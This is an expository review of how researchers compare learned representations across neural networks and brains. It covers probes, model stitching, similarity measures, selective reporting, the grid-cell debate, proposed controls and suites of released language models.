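In an example with invented figures, a researcher sends 10,000 part-of-speech labels in blocks of 100, 900 and 9,000. With 45 tags, the first block takes 549 bits. With network A, the later blocks take 1 bit and 0.3 bits per label, bringing the total to 4,149 bits. With network B, they take 4 bits and 1.5 bits per label, bringing the total to 17,649. After training on all 10,000 labels, the probes might be 97% accurate on both networks, but B needs more than four times as many bits because its probe had to learn more from the examples.

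Voita and Titov found this measure more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's settings. It also makes a powerful probe less likely to mask a poor representation, since arbitrary labels take many examples to memorise. But a layer that makes words easy to recognise will also give a short message for parts of speech, so the researcher still needs a word-identity baseline. Two networks may also give equally short messages while encoding the property in quite different ways, because each has its own probe.

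### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A network can contain a property that it never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the "rich catalogue" of information that probing found in networks between 2016 and 2019, and stress that its presence must be interpreted carefully. Researchers can test whether a property matters by removing it and seeing what changes.

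*Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's representations, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the property. BERT then runs its remaining layers and predicts words. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any removal of that size would do.

The results only partly matched the pipeline. When BERT could see all the words, a standard probe could identify broad parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. Removing this information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, although the pipeline puts parts of speech first. When the word to be predicted was hidden, the most important layers were around 3 and 12. The results for names of people, places and organisations fitted the pipeline better. Removing this information had the largest effect in the upper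 layers, lowering accuracy by 31 percentage points at layer 11.

Removal can understate the property's importance, because a later layer might still recover the property nonlinearly. The removed directions may also carry other information that correlates with parts of speech, in which case removal would overstate the property's importance.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the link between probe results and behaviour by comparing 32 models. One of their probes learns a matrix $B$ for which $\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$ approximates the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's dependency tree. They then tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

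Models whose syntax was easier to probe were not reliably better at the grammar test. The probe's score accounted for about 5% of the differences in overall performance, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The relationship was also not significant for subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend directly on syntax. Two of the three probes predicted how well models matched words like "himself" to the right noun. But a control probe trained only on similarities between word meanings also predicted performance on irregular word forms, so a correlation on a single grammatical task is weak evidence.

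Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe's results matched the model's on individual sentences. Each sentence pair tested a link, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Whether the probe found that link agreed with whether the model passed the test in only 40% to 60% of cases.

This shows that finding the same syntactic structure in two networks is a poor basis for predicting that they will handle grammar equally well. The models may still use syntax, because they might store it in a form that a linear probe misses, and the comparison across models involves no intervention. If removing syntax at corresponding depths in both networks caused the same new mistakes, that would be stronger evidence that they use it in the same way.

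### Is model stitching a stricter test?

Model stitching seems to avoid these problems by making one network use another's representation. A researcher takes the early layers of network A, $f_A$, and the later layers of network B, $g_B$, and freezes both. She then trains a small connecting layer $s$ between them to minimise the error of the combined network:

$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error}\big(g_B(s(f_A(x))),\,y\big)\big].$$

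If the combined network performs almost as well as B, the two representations seem interchangeable. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), two later studies stitched together networks that had learned the same task under different settings and found that performance dropped little, which suggested that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations.

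But the connecting layer is also a kind of probe, because it learns from the correct answers and B's later layers turn its output into a prediction. Suppose A has sorted images of handwritten digits into ten tight clusters, one for each digit. The connecting layer only has to move each cluster to a place where B gives the right answer. A linear layer can generally do this if A's representation has at least ten units. The combined network will then be accurate even if A and B arrange the images within each cluster in unrelated ways.

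Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together networks with very different biases, as well as networks that had learned different tasks from different kinds of data. They even replaced the first network with random noise arranged in clusters and successfully stitched it into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. The noise contained nothing learned from images, so successful stitching isn't by itself evidence that two networks learned the same things.

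Stitching can also fail to distinguish between the layers of a network. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that stitching worked even between distant layers, although each layer had been expected to be compatible with only a few nearby ones. One explanation the paper considers is that networks preserve more detail from the image than people assumed. Another possibility is that the connecting layer makes up for much of the difference.

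*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper limit on stitching error from kernel alignment, a family of similarity measures that includes CKA. Strong alignment can therefore guarantee that stitching works well. This doesn't solve the problem, because stitching can also work well without strong alignment, as the experiment with noise illustrates.

One remedy is direct matching, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce B's own activations for the same inputs as closely as possible, without using the correct answers. The layer then has to reproduce how B distinguishes one handwritten 7 from another, as well as put each digit's cluster in roughly the right place. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends direct matching as a compromise between comparing only the arrangement of activations and comparing only performance.

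*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts Smith and colleagues' criticism and traces the failure to invariance, meaning the changes in an input that a network ignores. Suppose every ball in a set of pictures is red and every box is blue. Network A recognises the objects by shape and network B by colour. Stitching will succeed because either property gives the right answer, but a blue ball would reveal the difference. The connecting layer can even use helpful information that neither network had relied on. The paper's method accounts for the networks' invariances, and in its experiments it distinguished networks that relied on different cues and greatly reduced this kind of shortcut.

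## Could selective reporting account for the published agreement?

Researchers choose the probes, layers and test sets, and a published paper usually shows only some of the combinations they tried. Selective reporting means publishing only the analyses that came out well. It doesn't require dishonesty. A researcher who gets a low score may suspect a mistake, try another layer or measure, and stop once the result looks sensible.

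### Counting the possible analyses

Suppose a researcher comparing two networks can choose among six similarity measures (such as CKA, RSA and mutual kNN), five rules for selecting layers (such as the last layer, the middle layer or the best-scoring pair) and four sets of test inputs. She can also leave the activations alone, scale each input's representation to length 1, or remove the first principal component. These choices allow 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 analyses. If she also trains one of the networks from three random seeds and keeps the best run, there are 1,080, and a choice between two thresholds for what counts as a match doubles this to 2,160.

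If the networks are unrelated and each of the 360 analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, 18 of them will come out positive on average. The chance of at least one false positive among $m$ independent analyses is

$$1-0.95^m,$$

which is 23% for five analyses and 64% for 20. The 360 analyses overlap, because scaling the representations may hardly change a CKA score, for example. They might be worth only 20 independent ones, but even then she would more likely than not find something to report.

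False positives of this kind can't explain most of the published agreement. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the search over layers, all 204 of Huh and colleagues' model pairs still agreed more than chance would explain. Selection more plausibly explains the size of a score. Suppose 20 independent analyses of the same two networks give scores that vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 will be about 0.39 on average, so a paper that reports only that score exaggerates a real similarity by nearly a third. Selection can also produce a trend across models. It can even make a particular feature seem to emerge from training by itself, and neuroscientists have argued about one such case since 2022.

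### Do networks reinvent grid cells?

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice. Place cells, in the hippocampus, each fire at only one or a few places. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, the ability of animals to keep track of their position by adding up their own movements.

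Several groups trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, to do path integration, and reported that some units developed grid patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, make this claim for networks whose activations can't be negative. If networks that had never received brain data arrived at the same unusual code as mammals, that would be a striking case of convergence and would suggest that the code's function is path integration.

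Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test how often they develop units that resemble grid cells. Each network received a starting position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, followed by a series of velocities, and had to estimate its current position. The researchers mapped each unit's average activity across the arena and calculated a grid score, which is high if the map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. They counted a network as having grid-like units if at least one unit scored above 0.8. Most networks learned to track their position to within 10 cm, but few had even one grid-like unit.

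Whether grids developed depended mainly on the format in which a network had to output its position. Networks that output coordinates, or a distance and an angle, didn't develop grids. Other networks had many output units that each responded to their own spot in the arena, like simplified place cells. These networks didn't develop grids either if the response around the spot was a single bell curve. Grids appeared when the researchers subtracted a wider bell curve from a narrow one, leaving a ring of inhibition around the spot, and even then only for certain shapes of the resulting curve.

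The mathematics of pattern formation, which Sorscher and colleagues had applied to such networks, shows why the shape matters. Let the narrow curve have height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and the wide one height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. In two dimensions, the strength of a wave with wavenumber $k$ ($2\pi$ divided by the wavelength) in this response is proportional to

$$\tilde f(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

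To a first approximation, training favours the wavenumber $k$ with the largest $\tilde f(k)^2$. With a single bell curve ($\alpha_I=0$), that is $k=0$, which means uniform activity. With two curves of equal height and widths of 12 and 24 cm, uniform activity is still about 100 times as strong as the strongest wave. If the narrow curve is instead 3.57 times as high as the wide one, the two nearly cancel at $k=0$, and a wave about 75 cm long becomes 14 times as strong as the uniform activity. Doubling both widths doubles this wavelength. The grid spacing in the trained networks also depended on the width of the output responses, which the researchers chose.

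According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier papers described curves of equal height, but the code rescaled each curve with a softmax function, which makes the values sum to 1 across the output units. Networks trained on the curves as described didn't develop grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried many other heights within the range where the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than networks trained with the softmax version. That run used a height ratio of 3.57, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly. A paper that reported only the successful run would have been accurate but very misleading.

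The networks also lacked some features of the brain's system. Real grid cells form several groups, called modules, and the grid spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Almost all the networks developed only one module. Real place cells fire in areas of varying size, and a single cell can fire in several places. When the researchers gave the output units this variety, the networks still tracked their position, but the grids disappeared.

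### What the two sides concede

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that these results agree with their theory, because grids appear when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. They had already reported in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) that the pattern depends on the outputs, specifically the shape of the place cells' responses, and their later paper treats the inhibitory ring as essential. If the theory is right, many of the 11,000 networks had settings that should never produce grids, so the low success rate partly reflects which settings the critics included. In their reply, Sorscher and colleagues also attribute some failures to an error in how the critics normalised the outputs, and report that grids survive when each output unit has several fields of the same size.

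Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that a theory about the shape of the outputs is not a theory of path integration. They point to Sorscher and colleagues' own experiment, in which autoencoders trained on the same outputs developed grid-like units, although they received no velocities and so had no path to integrate. This is the strongest point in the exchange because it shows that training on those outputs can produce grids without the task that was supposed to explain them.

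The two sides also disagree about how sensitive the grids are to the width of the output responses. Sorscher and colleagues found them robust for widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids could disappear. They got the same result when they increased the network size from 1,024 units to 4,096 to match the other group's settings. Both findings can be true, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge how fragile the grids are.

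Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square grids from outputs with a single bell curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a more elaborate network, which switched off half of the relevant units at random during training. When they reduced this dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, the grids vanished but the network still tracked its position. Xu and colleagues, an independent group, also obtained grids from such outputs only after adding another constraint.

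The dispute continues. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, is more favourable to the original claim and notes that Tang, Barron and Bogacz later supported the single-module result. It also says that networks optimised only to encode position efficiently can develop hexagonal grids whose axes differ between units, and that path integration aligns them. A peer reviewer objected that the paper blurs two uses of such models. One is to fix realistic constraints in advance and see whether grids appear, which would support the idea that grids serve the task. The other is to start from knowing what grids are for and adjust the constraints until grids appear, to learn which constraints the brain needs. Doing both at once is circular, because researchers would be choosing constraints that produce grids and then treating the grids as evidence.

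None of this proves selective reporting. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that researchers tried different targets and penalties until the units resembled grid cells, but they infer this from how specific the working settings are, not from a record of discarded runs. They also say that they object to how the papers presented path integration as the cause, not to fine-tuning itself.

The lesson for other convergence claims is limited as well. Neuroscientists described grid cells in 2005, so the modellers knew what they hoped to find. Someone who compares two new language models has no such known pattern to aim for. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some convergence. They suggest that any system that learns to find ripe apples in photographs will form some abstract representation of round red objects. But they doubt that the task alone determines how individual units respond, because a network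 can spread the same representation over its units in many ways.

### Does the choice of measure change the conclusion?

A researcher who can't aim for a known pattern can still choose the measure that makes two networks look most alike. To find out how much this choice matters, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 measures in *ReSi*, using networks whose relative similarity they had reason to know. Their benchmark covers 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

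Two of its six tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed. A good measure should find two networks' representations less similar the more the networks differ in accuracy, in one test, or in their answers to individual inputs, in the other. Three tests use groups of networks that Klabunde and colleagues trained differently, and two networks from the same group should score higher than two from different groups. In one of these tests, some groups learned from randomised labels. In another, the training data contained artificial clues that gave away the right answer more often for some groups than for others. In the third, the groups differed in how much the researchers altered the training examples to make the networks more robust. The remaining test checks whether neighbouring layers of a network score higher than distant ones.

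No measure did best throughout. These are the positions of five measures when the benchmark orders all 24 by their median rank:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Jaccard similarity divides the number of neighbours that two networks share by the number that appear in either neighbour set, so an input with a mutual kNN of $m$ has a Jaccard similarity of $m/(2-m)$. Jaccard similarity works best for vision models, while CKA works best for language models. Distance correlation, which compares tables of distances instead of dot products, ranks near the top in all three columns, but researchers use it much less.

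With randomised labels, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Aligned cosine similarity rotates one network's representations to fit the other's and then compares them input by input. For BERT models that classified film reviews, aligned cosine similarity separated the groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1, while CKA scored 0.59 and Jaccard similarity 0.35. For ResNet-18 image classifiers, CKA and Jaccard similarity both scored 1.00 and aligned cosine similarity only 0.45. A researcher using only aligned cosine similarity might conclude that randomised labels change BERT's representations much more than ResNet's, and one using only CKA might conclude the opposite.

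Preprocessing can matter just as much. Two of the measures find the rotation that best fits one representation to the other, and differ only in whether they first scale both to the same overall size. In one set of graph networks, the measure with scaling had a correlation of 0.63 with the similarity of the networks' predictions, while the measure without scaling had a correlation of −0.18.

These tests don't settle which measure to use when testing Huh and colleagues' claim. They cover only the last layer before the output, and they never compare a vision model with a language model. They also assume that networks trained differently have different representations, which Klabunde and colleagues admit they can't fully control. The benchmark also doesn't show that anyone picked a measure because of the result it gave. Klabunde and colleagues say researchers often choose measures without much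 justification, but that could just as well reflect habit as selective reporting.

### Rankings of brain-like networks

The same problem affects comparisons with brains. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the measure can change which networks rank as most brain-like. The grid-cell networks suggest one reason. Nayebi and colleagues found that linear combinations of one such network's units predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because networks of this kind had few grid cells and only one grid spacing.

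Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the linear fit gives higher scores to networks with many effective dimensions, much as it can favor wide layers when researchers compare language models with brains. They trained the same five network designs, calculated the effective dimension of each, and found that designs with more dimensions had higher published scores. They cautioned that this wasn't strong evidence. By 2023, however, they could cite two other groups that had found a similar relationship, one for macaque vision and one for human hearing. In all three cases, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the effective dimension. A ranking by linear fit may therefore be partly a ranking by dimension, and a measure that doesn't fit a separate weight to every unit, such as RSA, could rank the same networks differently.

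### How many comparisons go unpublished?

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Its extent in convergence research is unclear, and the studies discussed so far don't estimate it. None of them is known to have followed a preregistered plan, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Convergence research also has no register of planned studies to compare with the published ones, as medicine does for trials. Scores from different measures and test sets don't share a scale, so researchers can't combine them to look for gaps in the published results.

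The lack of an estimate isn't evidence of bias. Researchers do publish unfavourable results, such as Usama and Chang's finding that untrained language models resemble each other more than trained ones. Three groups have also repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on Wikipedia pictures and found agreement above chance, so the original result wasn't a one-off. These repetitions are a weaker check on how Huh and colleagues chose their test set, because a set that happened to favour agreement would do so each time. Herbst and colleagues' results are more informative, because they found a stronger trend with carefully described photographs than with the Wikipedia pictures. If Huh and colleagues had picked the Wikipedia set because it gave the strongest trend, the trend should have been weaker with other pictures.

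## Which controls would separate convergence from artifact?

Trying another set of photographs tests only one suspicion about a published result. Each deflationary explanation needs its own control, and each predicts something different from genuine convergence:

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right | Result under genuine convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The networks saw the same examples | Train on samples of one source with no examples in common | Similarity falls sharply | Similarity changes little |
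| Their sources share collection habits | Train on separately collected sources | Similarity falls towards the untrained level | Much of the learned similarity remains |
| They share an architecture | Compare untrained networks, and trained networks with different architectures | Untrained networks are just as similar, or similarity vanishes across architectures | Trained networks are more similar, even across architectures |
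| They share an objective | Change the objective but not the data | Similarity vanishes | Inputs keep most of the same neighbours |
| Chance | Shuffle the pairing of inputs | Shuffled scores are as high as the real one | The real score is well above them |
| A wide search over units or layers | Choose on one set of inputs, score on another | The score collapses on the second set | The score holds up |
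| A few dominant directions | Remove them from both networks | Similarity collapses but performance doesn't | Similarity remains, or performance collapses too |
| A favourable test set | Use larger and differently collected test sets | Agreement nearly disappears | Agreement remains |
| The probe supplied the structure | Probe untrained networks and arbitrary labels | The probe does about as well | The probe does clearly better on trained networks and real labels |
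| Selective reporting | Fix every analysis beforehand and report all of them | Only a few analyses show similarity | Most of them do |

The same two networks can pass one control and fail another, so a convincing study has to apply most of these controls together.

### Designing one study

To test whether image networks independently learn the same representation of animals, a team needs sources that record similar things in different ways, such as holiday photographs, motion-triggered wildlife cameras, farm security cameras and drone surveys, rather than random halves of one collection. The sources should show the same species in similar proportions. Otherwise, two networks may differ only because one had no cows in its training data. The team should also match the number of pictures and the quality of any labels, since Umar and Laio found that both affect similarity.

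The team draws two non-overlapping samples of pictures from each source and trains a network on every combination of sample, architecture, objective and random seed. The architectures could be a ResNet and a transformer, and the objectives could be filling in missing parts of a picture and recognising whether two fragments come from the same picture. With two seeds, this makes 64 networks and 2,016 pairs. Some pairs differ only in seed, some only in the source of their pictures, and some in every factor.

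Without this crossing, it is hard to tell why two networks differ. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that predict how simulated environments will change. Three of them started from transformer image encoders and became more alike, while one that started from a ResNet stayed different from them. The paper concludes that architecture strongly constrains what the networks learn. But with only one ResNet, the cause could be something else about that encoder, such as its earlier training. In the crossed study, both architectures learn from every source with both objectives.

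The team then has to choose its measures, and crossing objectives makes this choice more important. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised world, two contrastive learners with different objectives can agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. If one learner puts two inputs at a squared distance of $D$, the other puts them at

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

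where $t$ is a setting of the training objective called the temperature. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. Every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, so mutual kNN would be 1, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the networks see. The team could therefore plan to use both measures, and treat a fall in CKA alone as a change in distances, not as a failure to converge on neighbours. The theorem is only a guide, because several of its predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

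The team also has to choose layers before it sees any scores. Correcting for a search over layers isn't always a good substitute. In Meta's LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the highest CKA over all pairs of layers changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. To see how this can happen, suppose a small model's highest score is 0.60 and its threshold from shuffling is 0.20, while a large model's are 0.70 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.50 and 0.45, so the larger model looks less similar. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that produced the real score. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. It is therefore unclear whether CKA really stops rising with model size, as Gröger and colleagues had concluded.

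Fixing the analysis beforehand is practical. Shi and colleagues preregistered several of their tests, which is unusual in this field, and labelled at least one other analysis as exploratory. The team running the animal study should also state in its plan which scores would count against convergence. For example, it could commit to rejecting convergence across sources if different-source pairs score no higher than untrained networks.

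If the team doesn't know in advance which layers or units correspond, it can choose the pairs using one set of pictures and score them on another. All frames from one camera should go into the same set, because near-duplicates across the two sets could make a chance match score well on both. At least some of the test pictures should come from a fifth source that none of the networks trained on, so that the test doesn't favour any of them.

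Finally, the team reports three reference scores beside every result: the permutation null, the untrained baseline and the reseed ceiling. It can't take these scores from other studies, because the untrained baseline depends heavily on the measure and the models. Usama and Chang's untrained language models had a high average CKA, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports almost no similarity between untrained models on its own measure, which compares displacements between representations.

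### A worked example

Suppose the study produces these average CKA scores for networks with the same architecture and objective. All the figures are invented.

| Networks compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained, with the pairing of pictures shuffled | 0.05 |
| Untrained | 0.30 |
| Trained on different sources | 0.48 |
| Trained on the same source, with no shared pictures | 0.62 |
| Trained on the same pictures from different seeds (reseed ceiling) | 0.80 |

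Chance accounts for very little here. Training on the same source raises similarity from 0.30 to 0.62, a gain of 0.32. Networks trained on different sources would score about 0.30 if the gain came entirely from shared collection habits, and 0.62 if the source made no difference. They actually score 0.48, so 0.14 of the gain (44%) depends on sharing a source and 0.18 remains when the sources differ.

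A score of 0.48 is less than half of a perfect score but 60% of the ceiling, the score that two runs of the same network achieve. Shi and colleagues' analysis of simple linear networks helps explain why such runs don't reach 1. A network that multiplies its representation $h$ by weights $W$ to produce its output gives the same answers if it uses $Vh$ and $WV^{-1}$ instead, for any invertible matrix $V$. In their linear autoencoders, the random starting weights partly determine $V$, so the representations differ between runs. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this difference, but adding more data doesn't. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method, and a low ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that the networks learned different things about animals.

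The 44% is only a rough figure, because similarity scores aren't additive. Squaring every score in the table would leave all the comparisons in the same order, but the share that depends on the source would rise to 52%. The subtraction also assumes that the untrained similarity of 0.30 remains after training, which it may not.

A change of source can also lower similarity without any difference in collection habits, because one source may be noisier. We can extend Umar and Laio's linear model to two sources, A and B, that have the same true weights but different amounts of noise. If $\rho_{AA}$ and $\rho_{BB}$ are the correlations between networks trained on separate samples of the same source, the correlation across sources is

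$$\rho_{AB}=\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}.$$

With two examples per input number, and signal-to-noise ratios of 5 for source A and 1 for source B, $\rho_{AA}$ is 0.83, $\rho_{BB}$ is 0.50 and $\rho_{AB}$ is 0.65. If the team compared 0.65 only with 0.83, they would attribute the drop to collection habits when it came entirely from noise. They should therefore report the same-source score for each source. CKA in real networks needn't follow this formula exactly, but a cross-source score far below both same-source scores is much better evidence of a difference between the sources than one that lies between them.

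The number of networks can also make the result look more certain than it is. The 64 networks produce hundreds of cross-source comparisons, but the four sources form only six pairs, and one unusual source affects three of them. The margin of error should reflect how much the result varies between sources, and training more networks on the same four sources won't reduce that variation.

### Changing one collection bias

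Separate data sources differ in many ways at once, so the crossed study can show that the source matters but not why. A more precise test is to change one known bias in the data and check whether both networks change in response.

Take the photographers who skip 63 of the 70 scenes in which a cow appears without grass. Two networks trained on their pictures both learn that cows and grass go together. The team obtains pictures of the missing barn scenes, adds some or all of them to both training sets, and retrains the networks. If they are contrastive learners that fit the data perfectly, the association they learn should change like this:

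| Missing scenes restored | Pointwise mutual information of cows and grass |
|---|---|
| 0 of 63 | 0.93 |
| 32 of 63 | 0.34 |
| 63 of 63 | 0 |

If both networks follow these values, their original agreement about cows and grass came from the photographers' habit. If neither changes, the agreement must have another cause. If only one network follows the data, the two had agreed for different reasons, which no similarity score would have shown. The team can also restore the scenes for only one network, after which the two should disagree about cows and grass but still agree that cows have four legs.

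Barn pictures are dark, so adding them also changes how much the networks learn about darkness. The test needs a control that adds equally dark pictures without animals, which would show whether this affects the result.

Changing a known bias gives stronger evidence than a correlation between overlap and similarity because researchers can predict which part of the representation will move, in which direction and by roughly how much. But they can only change biases they have thought of, so if they change ten and most of the similarity remains, a bias they haven't thought of could still be responsible.

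### Worlds with known structure

In a synthetic world, researchers know the true structure because they built it, so they can vary the world and the way they collect data from it independently. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with a map of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small transformers without the cities' coordinates, using only numbered cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross. Each of the seven kinds of question revealed the same map in a different way.

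Networks that learned one kind of question arranged the cities quite differently from one another, even when they differed only in their random seed. Networks that learned two or three kinds were more alike, even when they had no kind of question in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the upper layers. The networks that learned one kind were also accurate, so the higher similarity didn't simply come from better performance. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer workable representations.

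One network in Park's experiment provides an accidental control. It was trained only on the crossing question, failed to learn it, and had near-zero CKA with the other networks. It received the same city numbers as input, so the numbers can't explain the high scores. A further control would give one network a scrambled map, in which each city number has another city's coordinates. If the shared map caused the similarity, that network's CKA with the others should fall to chance.

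The experiment used one architecture, and Park notes that a full test of the platonic hypothesis would need several. The experiment's world is also unusually favourable to convergence, because it is a flat map with only two dimensions and the answers contain no errors or omissions. The result shows that a shared world can lead networks trained on different tasks to similar representations, but not that this happens with web data.

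Synthetic worlds can also separate structure from notation. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small language models on variants of the board game Othello, some of which had identical rules but different symbols for the moves. The models' representations of these games matched after a single rotation that worked across layers, so the match didn't depend on the symbols. However, each model learned a mixture of games and may have reused one representation of the board for all of them. Testing convergence would require training separate networks, each on one notation.

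Researchers can't tell how a network will represent a world just from knowing that world. Networks trained on Othello represent whether each square is black, white or empty. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a network trained on Sudoku instead represents the game's constraints, which depend on the digits already present in each row, column and box. A researcher who looked only for the contents of each cell could miss a structure that two Sudoku networks share.

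Researchers can even reach opposite conclusions about the same network. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan and judged from the routes the models generated that their internal maps were incoherent. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the internals of the best model, which made legal turns 99% of the time, and found a highly faithful map. Researchers had the city's real street plan in both cases but tested the network in different ways.

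One useful control is to derive the expected representation before looking at the activations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, did this for synthetic processes made of several parts. A network could track the probability of every combination of the parts' states, or it could track each part separately. For five independent parts with three states each, the first option takes 242 numbers, because the 243 probabilities add up to 1, and the second takes 10. Shai and colleagues worked out what each option would look like in the activations and found that transformers learn the second. If two separately trained networks both match such a prediction, an analysis artifact is a much less likely explanation than if they only match each other.

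### What researchers can test with existing models

Training 64 networks takes a lot of compute, but several groups have released sets of language models trained with different corpora or random seeds. The groups built these sets for other purposes, such as finding which data produce the best models, so much of the work of comparing the models' representations remains to be done.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each size and corpus. Some of the corpora can serve as data interventions. For example, models trained on Dolma, a standard corpus, can be compared with models trained on Dolma without Reddit posts or without computer code. Several corpora apply different quality filters to the same web corpus, which comes close to changing one collection habit while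 keeping the source the same. Others mix two corpora, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the data from one of them, so researchers can check whether similarity changes steadily with the share.

For the 1-billion-parameter models, all three seeds ran to the end, so comparing them gives a reseed ceiling for each corpus. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned computation, so a fair comparison would have to use the first run's checkpoint saved at the same stage. The main weakness is that most of the 25 corpora consist largely of Common Crawl pages, so networks trained on different corpora can still draw on the same web archive.

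Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) offer a wider contrast in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, where they trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on nine corpora with the same architecture and training procedure. One corpus is the English part of Common Corpus, which shares few pages with the largest websites in FineWeb. Another is FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Comparing the models trained on these two would be a reasonable first test of whether representations remain similar when the training data come from different sources.

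Differences in performance complicate this comparison, because the Common Corpus models did worst at every size. If they resemble the other models less, the reason may be that they learned less. Nezhurina and colleagues released checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers could compare the final Common Corpus model with an earlier FineWeb-Edu model that predicts neutral text equally well. Matching models by average test score would work poorly, because models with similar averages can differ widely on individual tests. The largest models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on MixtureVitae, another of the nine corpora, have similar averages over 11 tests, but the MixtureVitae model scores much higher on two of them and lower on average over the other nine (0.59 compared with 0.64).

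All the models trained on the nine corpora also use a tokenizer that developers built from the Pile for an earlier model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Even a model trained only on Common Corpus therefore splits words according to statistics from the Pile. Researchers can avoid this for some models. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected openly licensed text from 30 sources and used it to build a new tokenizer and train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The first Comma model was trained on as much text as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 and has a similar design, so the two are a natural pair to compare.

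An openly licensed corpus can still overlap with ordinary ones. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia, questions and answers from StackExchange, scientific papers, code from public repositories and openly licensed pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots, and many ordinary corpora draw on the same sources. Kandpal and colleagues also trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on seven corpora, one of which, KL3M, consists almost entirely of government documents. KL3M is much less like a typical web corpus, but it also covers fewer subjects. A low similarity score could then mean that the networks learned different patterns from their sources or that one of them was trained on little text about cooking and sport. Restricting the test sentences to subjects that both corpora cover well would help to distinguish these explanations.

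*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best resource for measuring the reseed ceiling. It provides small models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the Pile. Each size has ten runs, which give 45 pairs to compare. Each run also includes a checkpoint from before training, so researchers can compare a trained network with its own untrained version. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches, so researchers can't use these runs to separate the two effects.

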